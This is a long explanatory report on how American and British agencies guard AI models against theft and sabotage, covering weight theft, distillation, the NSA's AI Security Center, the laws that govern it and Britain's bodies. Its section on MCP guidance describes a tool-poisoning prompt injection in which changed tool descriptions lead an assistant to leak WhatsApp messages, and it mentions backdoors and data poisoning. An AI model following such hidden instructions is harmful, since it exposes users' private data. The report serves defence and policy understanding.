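# How security agencies protect national AI systems from theft and sabotage

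## What is being protected, from whom, and by which agencies

Security agencies in the United States, Britain and allied countries now treat advanced AI models as assets that foreign states, criminals and rival companies will try to steal or damage. The agencies are also concerned about everything a model depends on, including the data behind it, the software and chips that run it, the data centres that house the chips, and the people who hold the passwords. A "national AI system" here means any AI system whose loss or failure would hurt the country, whoever owns it. The term covers software inside a military network as well as a company's best commercial model, and most leading models belong to private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

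The US National Security Agency (NSA) web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. The NSA's AI Security Center and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body, were renamed as a result, but earlier documents use their old names.

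### The life of a model and its weak points

To build a language model, developers first gather and clean huge amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web. During training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The final numbers, called weights, encode nearly everything the model can do. In the last stage, deployment, the company loads the weights onto servers and lets customers send requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data.

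Attackers have something to gain at every stage, and what they can steal differs from what they can damage.

Organisations often keep training data in a single location so that the training run can fetch it efficiently, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes in supply-chain guidance co-signed by the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An intruder who reaches that location can copy any private or secret records it holds. The intruder can also plant false material there, which is called data poisoning and is hard to detect in such a large collection. An attacker can poison the data without breaking in if the developer collects it from a source the attacker already controls.

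During training, the main targets for theft are code and know-how. A model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts before training begins, takes up far less storage space than the weights, and many engineers need to know it, so someone can steal it by memorizing it. Damage at this stage often comes from outside, because developers build on other people's software packages, datasets and ready-made models. A saved model file can contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which such files repeatedly appeared on popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks.

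Once training ends, an attacker can copy the weights or edit them. Editing can make the model worse at everything or at only one subject. It can also install a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model still passes ordinary tests.

Once a model is deployed, outsiders can attack it without entering the company's network. By sending carefully chosen requests, they can sometimes recover pieces of the training data or work out whether it included a particular record. They can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a practice known as distillation. To do damage, they can craft inputs that fool the model, such as a spam message that an AI filter lets through, or knock the service offline. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide by seven agencies from five countries, says attackers may also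 take over an AI system that an organisation already runs and use it for their own purposes.

### Theft and sabotage

Congress told the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from "theft or sabotage" by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Theft means taking weights, code, training methods or data without permission. Sabotage means deliberately making an AI system wrong, unreliable or unavailable.

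Security specialists would sort the same harms under the older headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Theft breaches confidentiality, while sabotage attacks integrity or availability. A defence ministry might, for example, use a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs. If a foreign service copies the model's weights, the ministry loses confidentiality, and the service can test on its own computers which kinds of camouflage the model misses. If someone slips doctored pictures into the training data so that the model mistakes any launcher with a certain painted mark for a farm lorry, the ministry loses integrity. If an attacker shuts down the data centre when analysts need the model, the ministry loses availability.

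The ministry would notice the shutdown within minutes but might never notice the copying, because the original stays in place and works as well as before. The painted mark is arguably worse, since the ministry keeps trusting a system that an enemy partly controls.

Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. The simplest way to keep weights secret is to store them on machines with no outside connection, but then nobody could use the model over the internet. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, identifies this as a constraint on commercial developers, whose customers expect the model to be online at all hours.

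Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, and distillation is a standard method that companies use on their own models. RAND's researchers still list it as a way to steal a model, because they count mimicking the weights as well as copying them. The distinction matters in practice because a prosecutor has a more familiar case against someone who stole a file than against someone who paid for a model's answers in breach of the terms of service.

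### Why stolen weights differ from a stolen document

A thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who steals a blueprint must still understand it, find the materials, hire people with the right skills and build the thing. According to RAND, running stolen weights requires only computing power and the model's architecture, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

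Training a model costs far more than running one. RAND's report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, with a thousand making about 750 words). At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Prices have changed since 2024, but someone who steals a model still avoids the cost of training it. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company can close the account of a customer who asks its model for help with a cyberattack, but it has no such control over someone who runs a private copy.

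The owner of a stolen weight file cannot get the copy back. A company can change a stolen password, and a government can move an agent whose name has leaked, but a stolen weight file keeps working wherever it goes. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Its report cites press accounts of leaks at Meta and at Mistral, a French developer.

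The defender has some advantages. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, and one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line, which gives a watchful company time to notice. A stolen model also becomes outdated as the developer builds newer versions. And a thief needs a great many chips to serve millions of users, though not to serve a team of hackers.

Experts disagree about how much weight to give that last point. According to an account published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a member asked witnesses at a hearing whether distillation was the most significant threat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it a major issue but said that access to computing power was "up there" too. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to the model weights, and said the United States was "not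 in a position to safeguard" them if the party decided to take them. That is one expert's judgement, though RAND's researchers had reached a similar view of the strongest attackers two years earlier.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Foreign states have the widest range of motives. A state may want a rival's best model to catch up without paying for the research. It may want to study the model an opposing army uses, or keep a way to break that model ready for a crisis. States also have the most people and money. RAND's report collects some rough figures. An FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites. These figures cover hacking in general and give little indication of how much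 of the effort goes into AI.

Criminal groups want money, so they might demand a ransom for stolen data or for restoring a service they have shut down. They might also run a stolen model without safeguards to write fraudulent messages. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts opportunistic criminals at the bottom of the scale of attackers and well-funded states at the top. Criminals are usually less patient than states and often move on to an easier victim.

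Insiders differ from the others because they start with access. An employee may act out of greed or resentment, or because a foreign service has bribed or threatened them. A foreign service may also have placed them in the job. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The experts disagreed widely about what the most capable attackers can do, but they came close to agreeing that the risk from insiders is significant and deserves serious effort.

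Members of Congress share the worry. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), a group of senators wrote to the heads of nine AI companies in April 2026 to ask, among other things, how they vet staff and watch for insider threats. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of those have privileged access to weights. The question about access is more relevant to the danger than the headcount, because you can't tell from nationality alone what a person can reach or intends to do, and citizens can also be bribed.

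Competitors want a better product for less money. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also assessed that the Chinese government likely knew. If they are right, competitors and the state are hard to separate in this case. But this is an uncertain intelligence judgement, and the government could have known about the campaign without directing it.

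### Which agency does what

In both the United States and Britain, four kinds of organisation share this work, and the two countries' versions match up fairly well.

| Kind of work | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ |
| Civilian cyber defence | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ |
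| Counterintelligence and police work | FBI | MI5, together with the police |
| Testing and standards | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute |

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which can reveal that a foreign hacking group has picked a target. It also protects the codes and networks that carry the US government's secrets, which gives it authority over national security systems, the government networks that carry classified, military or intelligence work. Its AI Security Center concentrates on those networks and on the defense industrial base, the private companies that supply the military. The NSA has no general authority to watch an American AI company's network for intruders. It depends on the company's consent, because surveillance law generally requires a court order before the agency may target anyone inside the country. GCHQ does the same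 two jobs for Britain. It needs a warrant to intercept communications, which a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves.

Civilian cyber defence is mostly advice, warnings and help after a break-in. CISA can order civilian federal departments to fix a known weakness in their systems, but it has no such power over AI companies. When the agencies published their accusations about distillation, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, could only "strongly urge" AI companies to protect themselves. The NCSC similarly publishes guidance and helps victims, but it is not a regulator.

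The FBI both hunts foreign spies and investigates crimes, and its agents can seek search warrants and make arrests. Britain separates these roles. MI5 investigates espionage and sabotage inside the country but has no power of arrest, so it works with the police when an arrest is needed. An arrest can stop a thief from taking more and may deter others, but it can't retrieve weights that have already gone abroad, so counterintelligence officers would much rather hear about a suspicious employee early.

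Testing bodies assess what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer networks, but they do not guard it. Their findings help show how much protection the model should get. One such body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that CAISI's tasks include unclassified evaluations of national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

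CAISI is small for the task. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. According to the same report, CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

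### Why the agencies need the companies

A foreign power that wants to steal a missile design usually has to break into a system run by the government or by a contractor bound by strict security rules. The leading AI models sit on commercial servers, and the companies that own the models decide who may log in, how long to keep login records and whom to hire. So RAND's researchers addressed their recommendations to those companies and not to the government.

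Security agencies and AI companies need information from each other. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that hackers abroad have a working password for an AI company's systems. The agency has to find someone at the company it is allowed to tell, and tell them enough to act on without revealing how it found out. Only the company can then search its login records for the intruder, cancel the password and check whether anyone has copied the weights. If the company doesn't share what it finds, the NSA never learns what the hackers were after and can't warn the next target.

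This exchange lost some of its legal support when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 January 2026. The act had set up a voluntary process for companies and federal agencies to share signs of an attack with each other. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that Congress was still considering a renewal. The senators' letters from the same month suggest there is much the government doesn't know. Their questions, as listed by Senator Banks's office (2026), include whether the companies could prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models and whether they have any policy of telling the government when they detect a threat.

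Companies have reason to protect what they spent so much to build. But they weigh the cost of security against their own losses, and a theft could also harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Strict controls slow researchers down every day, which matters to a firm racing its rivals, while a theft may never happen. Reporting a break-in is also awkward for a company because it may alarm customers and invite lawsuits.

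The government can compel AI companies in some ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It used its powers over the export of technology that officials believe could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a news report on Representative Liccardo's website. These export controls limit who may receive a model, but Anthropic and the companies that host its models still do the daily work of guarding the weights.

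## The NSA's AI Security Center and the laws behind it

Because the companies guard the weights themselves, the NSA mostly advises them on what to guard against and how. It does this through its AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. He said the United States had the advantage in AI but could not take it for granted, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center*. He wanted the agency to understand the weaknesses of AI systems and the foreign intelligence services that threaten them. It also had to ensure that "malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities", according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*.

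Nakasone formed the centre by bringing together AI security work that the NSA was already doing, as Clark reported in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, an article for the Defense Department's news service. The centre then became the agency's focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and ways of assessing risk. A year after the announcement, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said it was most useful for protecting intellectual property and for defending models so that people use them properly.

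Nakasone put the centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the unit where the NSA works with private companies and foreign partners to protect the defense industrial base. Most of the NSA works at secure sites on classified networks, so it is hard for outside engineers to talk to. The Collaboration Center already had contacts at companies and experience working with them. The AI centre needed both because Nakasone expected it to work with industry, national laboratories, universities and allied governments (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023).

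### Turning intelligence into advice

The centre's three stated aims, which it calls tenets, are to detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems that affect the United States and its allies, to build partnerships with industry and experts, and to develop, evaluate and promote good security practice. The NSA treats this work as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity that covers a model's whole development. A conventional security team would guard the server a model runs on, but it might never ask where the training pictures came from or who had edited them.

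The centre's main advantage over a private security firm is supposed to be secret intelligence, which it has to pass on without exposing the source. NSA analysts first write a highly classified report that describes the intercepted messages, followed by a shorter version that might give only the name of a doctored software package and the signs of a break-in. Intelligence officers call the boundary between the two versions a tear line, because the reader could tear off the lower part of the page and pass it on. If many organisations use the package, the centre can publish general advice that doesn't mention the foreign intelligence service.

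After these steps, the company knows what to look for, but perhaps not who is behind the attack or how sure the NSA is. It may need to know both before it takes a product offline. The NSA can instead show the full report to a company employee with a security clearance, but that person can't explain the problem to uncleared colleagues, who may have to fix it.

The NSA says the centre brings "a hacker mindset to defense" and will "preemptively intervene", but its web page gives no examples. Any successes may well be secret, so outsiders have to judge the centre mainly by what it publishes.

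### What the centre publishes

The table below draws on lists of NSA news and guidance. Where the agency names no audience, the last column gives the one implied by the subject.

| Date | Subject | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Developing AI systems securely | Developers, providers and owners of AI systems |
| 15 April 2024 | Running AI systems that an outside developer built | Owners of national security systems and defense companies |
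| 22 May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use | Organisations that train or operate AI |
| 3 December 2025 | Adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control machinery | Operators of industrial equipment |
| 13 March 2026 | Risks in the AI supply chain | Organisations that build or buy AI |
| 30 April 2026 | Adopting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision | Organisations that plan to use agents |
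| 20 May 2026 | The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software | Developers, and organisations that use the protocol for important work |
| 8 September 2026 | Chinese companies' distillation of American models | American AI companies |
| 20 October 2026 | Preparing for incidents during training and evaluation | Organisations that train and test AI |

The NSA credits the centre with the data guidance of May 2025 and the protocol guidance of May 2026, and lists it among the issuers of the October 2026 document. The NSA produced several of the other documents with CISA or allied agencies. Most of these documents help organisations that use AI, and only the distillation advisory is mainly about someone taking an American company's model.

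The guidance on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good example of the centre's advice because it is long, technical and issued by the centre alone. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a common message format that lets a model use outside tools and data. Without a common format, a developer might have to write a separate connection for every combination of model and tool. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) explains the format with an AI travel assistant. The user asks for a trip abroad, and the app passes the request to a language model. The model determines that flight times are needed and writes a structured request. Software called the client turns this into an MCP message and sends it to a server, which selects the right tool. The tool looks up the flights, and the answer returns along the same path.

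The NSA's main complaint is that MCP leaves security to whoever builds each system. The protocol doesn't require users or programs to prove who they are, and many builders skip that step. Even where a user must approve a tool before its first use, the tool's behavior can often change later without new approval.

In one case in the NSA's guidance, researchers showed how an attacker could exploit this. They added a malicious server to a system in which an assistant was connected to WhatsApp through a trusted tool. The server's own tool had a harmless description when the user installed it. After the second use, the server replaced the description with one that contained hidden instructions, and the assistant exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The attack worked because a language model reads both a tool's description and the user's request as text, and can mistake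 one for the other.

A second case is closer to the theft of AI secrets. Programmers often keep code on GitHub, where some collections of files are public and others private. A user who connected GitHub through its MCP server gave the tools access to everything the user could reach. A compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public collection. Someone could steal an AI company's training software this way without breaking into its network.

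The NSA recommends keeping tools that handle public data apart from tools that handle sensitive data, and running the MCP server locally when the data is private. It also tells organisations to filter outgoing connections, confine each tool to the resources it needs, and treat every tool's output as untrusted. It further advises them to log each request and search their own networks for unapproved MCP servers. These measures overlap on purpose. In the WhatsApp case, separation could have kept the malicious server away from the messages. If separation had failed, the filter might have stopped the messages from leaving, and the log would have helped investigators find out what happened.

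Companies don't have to follow the guidance, and only MCP's maintainers can change the protocol. All 25 works the guidance cites are public, including blog posts by security firms, academic papers and the protocol's own documentation, so readers can check the NSA's reasoning. But they can't tell whether secret intelligence added anything, beyond perhaps persuading the NSA that the subject was urgent.

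### Section 6504: the centre becomes law

Nakasone created the centre by his own decision, so a later director could have closed it the same way. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2024, in section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the section's four subsections in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*.

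Subsection (a) defines "counter-artificial intelligence" as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate the system. The purpose must be to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an "adjacent" one. An attacker who sends thousands of test pictures to a military image classifier to find a paint pattern that fools it is practising counter-AI, even before anyone paints a vehicle. The definition excludes a researcher who runs the same test to help the developer fix the flaw. Including "adjacent" systems extends the definition to attacks that pass through the model to reach something else, such as a customer database connected to a chatbot.

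Distillation is harder to classify. It extracts information about a model's behaviour, but it counts as counter-AI only if it also subverts the model's confidentiality. A developer could argue that its model's abilities are confidential, though a distiller could reply that the developer sells the model's answers to anyone who pays.

Subsection (b) gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish the centre within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The centre had already existed for more than a year, so the deadline mattered little. But because the law also specifies the centre's place within the agency, a director who wanted to move it would probably now need Congress to change the law.

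Subsection (c) requires the centre to develop guidance to prevent or limit counter-AI, and to promote the secure adoption of AI by managers of national security systems and by the defense industrial base. It also lets the director assign the centre any other functions the director considers appropriate, but that clause gives the centre no power to inspect an AI company, order it to fix something or fine it.

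Subsection (d) lets the director close the centre, but not before December 2027, three years after the act. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report on the reasons, including the centre's effectiveness and what else the NSA could do with the resources. The closure wouldn't need congressional approval, so Congress would have to pass a new law to stop it.

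### Section 6601: guidance against theft and sabotage

Section 6504 is aimed at people who probe and manipulate AI systems, and it doesn't mention the simpler crime of stealing a copy of a model. Congress addressed theft in section 6601 of the FY2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section amends the earlier law to give the centre a new function, writing guidance on defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025).

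The guidance must contain three elements. For one of them, the director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on problems specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage. This requirement covers sabotage, although the new function mentions only theft.

The director must also identify the parts of the AI supply chain and product life cycle that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them. An unpublished training method might help such a state build a better model, and write access to a training dataset would let it damage an American model. A complete list would also be useful to a foreign spy, so the NSA has good reason to keep some of it secret.

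The remaining element is a set of strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from attacks by hostile states. Companies' security staff will recognise these verbs, which match long-standing headings in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Recovery is useful after sabotage, because a company can retrain a poisoned model or restore a clean copy. It helps much less after theft, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

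The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies on a voluntary basis, and may provide them with computing resources, but is not required to do either. The director must publish the guidance, but can do so in classified or unclassified form and chooses who receives it. Congress set no deadline and asked for no progress report.

### The more ambitious bill

Six months before section 6601 became law, Representative Darin LaHood introduced a more detailed version of it, H.R. 3919. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". A section with nearly the same name then appeared in the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The final law uses the term "guidance" and omits much of LaHood's text, so section 6601 appears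 to be what remained of the proposal after negotiations.

LaHood's bill would have required the director to give Congress a first report after 90 days and a final one, including a public version, after 270. If the December 2025 law had kept that timetable, the final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. The bill would also have required NSA staff to interview experts, visit AI facilities and review the companies' own safety and security policies. They would have had to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND.

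The two texts also treat theft differently. H.R. 3919 covers any unauthorised acquisition, replication or appropriation of a model or its components, including through "exploitation of public interfaces". A company that distils a rival's model uses a public interface to replicate part of it, so the bill would probably have treated unauthorised distillation as theft. Section 6601 doesn't define theft, so the NSA's director decides whether the guidance should cover distillation.

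Section 6601 is also narrower in that it concerns only hostile states, whereas LaHood's bill included other "highly resourced" attackers, which could mean a rich criminal group or a large foreign company. But Section 6601 refers to AI technologies in general, while the bill covered only AI that the director judged would pose a grave threat in the wrong hands, such as a system that matched human experts in cyberattack or in work on biological weapons.

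The biggest difference is the government's own role. H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA identify which levels of security, if any, require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI. The agency would then have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. The description would have had to cover weight protection, staff vetting, security clearances, access control, counterintelligence and emergency plans.

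Supporters of such an exercise can argue that a company may be unable to stop a determined foreign intelligence service by itself, and that it would be better to work out what a government project would involve before a major theft than in the week after one. But the project would have drawbacks. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get an American clearance, so a secure project might lose some of the people it needed most. It would also give the government direct control of a powerful technology that private companies now compete to develop. LaHood seems to have expected some alarm, because his bill states that the question about security levels does not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement. Section 6601 leaves out the whole subject.

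### The missing guidance and the bills for 2027

Almost a year after section 6601 became law, the NSA did not appear to have published the guidance the law requires. Its public library listed titles up to 23 November 2026, and the NSA presented none of the AI documents there as the required guidance. Some of them cover parts of the subject. The March 2026 supply-chain document relates to the second required element, and the distillation advisory covers one way of taking AI technology.

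The NSA may still have followed the law. Congress allowed a classified version, and the public library leaves out some documents that readers can open only with a Defense Department identity card. The director may already have sent guidance to a few companies. But a secret document would do little to help a start-up without cleared staff, or a data-centre contractor the NSA had overlooked.

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. Section 701 of the bill would have the centre run a three-year trial in sharing intelligence with AI companies on subjects including break-ins, sabotage, poisoned supply chains and attempts to copy a model's abilities. The centre would write rules for removing secret sources from reports, using methods such as tear lines. Companies could use what they learned only to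 defend against foreign misuse of American AI.

The trial would create a regular channel for the exchange that now depends on someone at the NSA finding the right person at a company. But it would cover only those who supply AI services to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, so a company with valuable weights and no government customers would be excluded. The draft also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", which is an odd requirement for a company and would need to be clarified in a final text. The centre could not use the trial to set security standards.

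Under Section 704, the centre would offer outside researchers a secure, subsidised test-bed for studying AI security. They could examine a company's model there before its release if the company agreed. The NSA could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information. Under the draft, the NSA would have to rely on computing resources from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

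The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the bill would write the centre into law, expand it, and strengthen information sharing about AI threats across the government. The House and Senate would have to agree on one text. They passed both earlier sections in December as part of the annual defence act, and the 2027 provisions could pass the same way.

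### A new name and a new structure

The centre's name changed in the autumn of 2026. The NSA still called it the AI Security Center when it released the MCP guidance in May, but by 20 October was using "Super Intelligence Security Center". The change follows Executive Order 14434, the presidential order on terminology. The rules on security, privacy and purchasing stay the same, according to instructions to the Marine Corps that The Vanguard USA (2026) describes. Sections 6504 and 6601 still use the old terms.

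A planned reorganisation of the whole NSA could affect the centre more. General Joshua Rudd, who became director in March 2026, wants five new organisations at headquarters, for AI, China, cybersecurity, support to combat forces, and global intelligence. A "mission director" would lead each one, according to a press report quoted in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026). ExecutiveBiz (2026), also relying on press reports, says the change was to begin in October and reach full capacity in January 2027. These accounts come largely from unnamed current and former officials.

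The retired Romanian general Alexandru Grumaz (2026) points out in *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* that it is unclear whether the new organisations will replace the NSA's existing directorates or sit on top of them. The AI Security Center's place is also unclear. Its subject suggests the AI organisation, but Rudd seems at least as interested in using AI as in securing it. The agency has given its staff a desktop AI assistant called "Ask Mary" and has worked to gain access to commercial models. Section 6504 ties the centre to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which would fit more naturally under cybersecurity. There the AI Security Center would work alongside people who protect systems, whereas in an AI organisation it would compete for money with projects that speed up the agency's own spying.

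### Attack and defence in one agency

The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. Its director also heads US Cyber Command, the military's force for fighting in computer networks, so one person is in charge of American cyber defence, cyber offence and electronic spying, as Fortune notes. Critics of this arrangement doubt that such an agency can be trusted to protect other people's systems.

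The NSA might find a flaw in a software package that AI developers use in both California and Beijing. If it tells the package's maintainers, they will fix the flaw, and all the package's users will be safer, including Chinese companies that the NSA may want to spy on. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw against those companies, but American companies remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. An agency with only a defensive mission would have no reason to keep quiet.

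Two past incidents partly support the critics. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers widely attribute to the NSA. Criminals and foreign states soon reused them, and one tool helped to spread WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals that year. An earlier incident gives reason to distrust the agency's advice. In 2013 news organisations reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness. NIST, which had included the generator in an official standard, then told users to stop relying on it.

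The NSA's defenders reply that breaking into networks teaches the agency how to protect them. Its hackers know which protections slow them down, and they notice combinations of small errors that a checklist would miss. The agency also watches foreign hackers at work, so it may learn of a new technique before the first American victim does. CISA and CAISI have no spies of their own. If Congress gave one of them the job, it would still depend on the NSA for the most valuable intelligence, and would receive it later and with more details removed.

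That reply is convincing about skill, but the critics worry mainly about motive. An agency can know how to fix a flaw and still prefer to leave it open. Under the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The NSA provides the secretariat, and outsiders rarely learn what the group decided in a given case. Section 710 of the Senate's 2027 bill covers the review of AI security weaknesses under this process, so at least some senators see that AI raises the same conflict.

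How much the conflict matters depends on what the NSA asks of companies. The danger is small with public advice such as the MCP guidance, because any competent engineer can check whether filtering outgoing connections is a good idea. It grows when the guidance is secret, since fewer people can spot bad advice. It is greatest when a company gives the NSA something in return, such as a report of a break-in or access to an unreleased model. Section 701 would shield companies' reports from public disclosure and preserve their trade-secret rights, but it doesn't expressly forbid the NSA from using the reports in its own operations abroad. A company might reasonably want a written promise that the NSA won't do this before describing the weak points of a model that foreign governments also use.

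Reorganising the agency has not settled the matter. In 2016 Mike Rogers, then the NSA's director, began to merge its offensive and defensive work in a programme called NSA21. The programme frustrated many staff, and the agency never fully carried it out. Rudd's plan seems to partly separate the two again. Grumaz reports that Rudd will revive Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's former elite hacking unit, with a substantially larger budget, and place it under the director for global intelligence. Cybersecurity would have its own director, who could argue for disclosing a flaw when the hackers wanted to keep it secret. Both directors would still answer to Rudd, who also commands the military's cyber forces.

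## Britain's agencies and the guidance written with allies

Britain also keeps electronic spying and cyber defence in one organisation. GCHQ hacks foreign networks, while its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps British organisations protect theirs. So when GCHQ's staff find a flaw in software that AI developers use, they must choose, like the NSA, whether to disclose it or keep it secret for spying. In 2018 GCHQ published an outline of how it decides. Officials start by assuming they should disclose the flaw. The chief executive of the NCSC, which is responsible for defence but is part of GCHQ, chairs the committee that oversees the process.

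### Who does what in Britain

The NCSC writes the guidance on computer security. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises on physical security, such as a site's doors and guards, and on personnel security, which concerns the people who work there. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests the most capable models. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and companies.

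Suppose a company in Manchester trains a model to read hospital scans. Its engineers could use NCSC guidance to decide who may change the training data and where to keep the weights. NPSA advice would help the company check a new employee's background, keep visitors away from the servers and prepare staff for foreign spies who pose as recruiters on LinkedIn. A LASR researcher might study how small a change to a scan can make such a model miss a tumour. The model would probably never be examined by the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on general-purpose systems that might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The company would still have to monitor its own network every day. If someone stole the weights, the police would investigate, joined by MI5 if a foreign state seemed to be involved.

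Ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has no power to demand access to models, so it depends on developers to grant it. The institute tests what models can do, has studied attacks on them, and helped run an experiment on poisoned training data.

The government announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024 (LASR, 2024). It contributed an initial £8.22 million and invited companies to add more, the trade body ADS reported in *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*. The government's contribution was then worth a little over $10 million, about what CAISI receives in a year. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, that money would pay for about 80 researchers for one year.

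*Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) names four partners that deliver the laboratory's work: the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science) and Plexal, a technology consultancy. On the government side, ADS lists GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, DSIT, the military's research laboratory and the AI Safety Institute.

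Oxford's researchers are studying risks that spread through AI supply chains and how ready different countries are to secure AI, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. LASR also aims to turn research into products that companies can sell. These accounts describe plans and topics more than finished results, so they give little basis for judging what the funding has achieved.

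A trade-press article, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, said the AI Safety Institute seemed to do much of the same work as LASR. Both bodies study how people misuse AI, but the institute mainly studies how a model could help someone harm others. LASR's partners also work on attacks against the models themselves.

### The guidelines of 2023

The NCSC led the writing of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, its best-known work on AI security, with the American agency CISA. The guidelines came out on 27 November 2023, a few weeks after Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The signatories include South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Nigeria's information technology agency. No Chinese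 agency is among them, though China had signed the summit's declaration earlier that month.

The NSA released the same text as one of its own information sheets (NSA, 2023), so the earliest entry in its list of AI guidance was largely British work.

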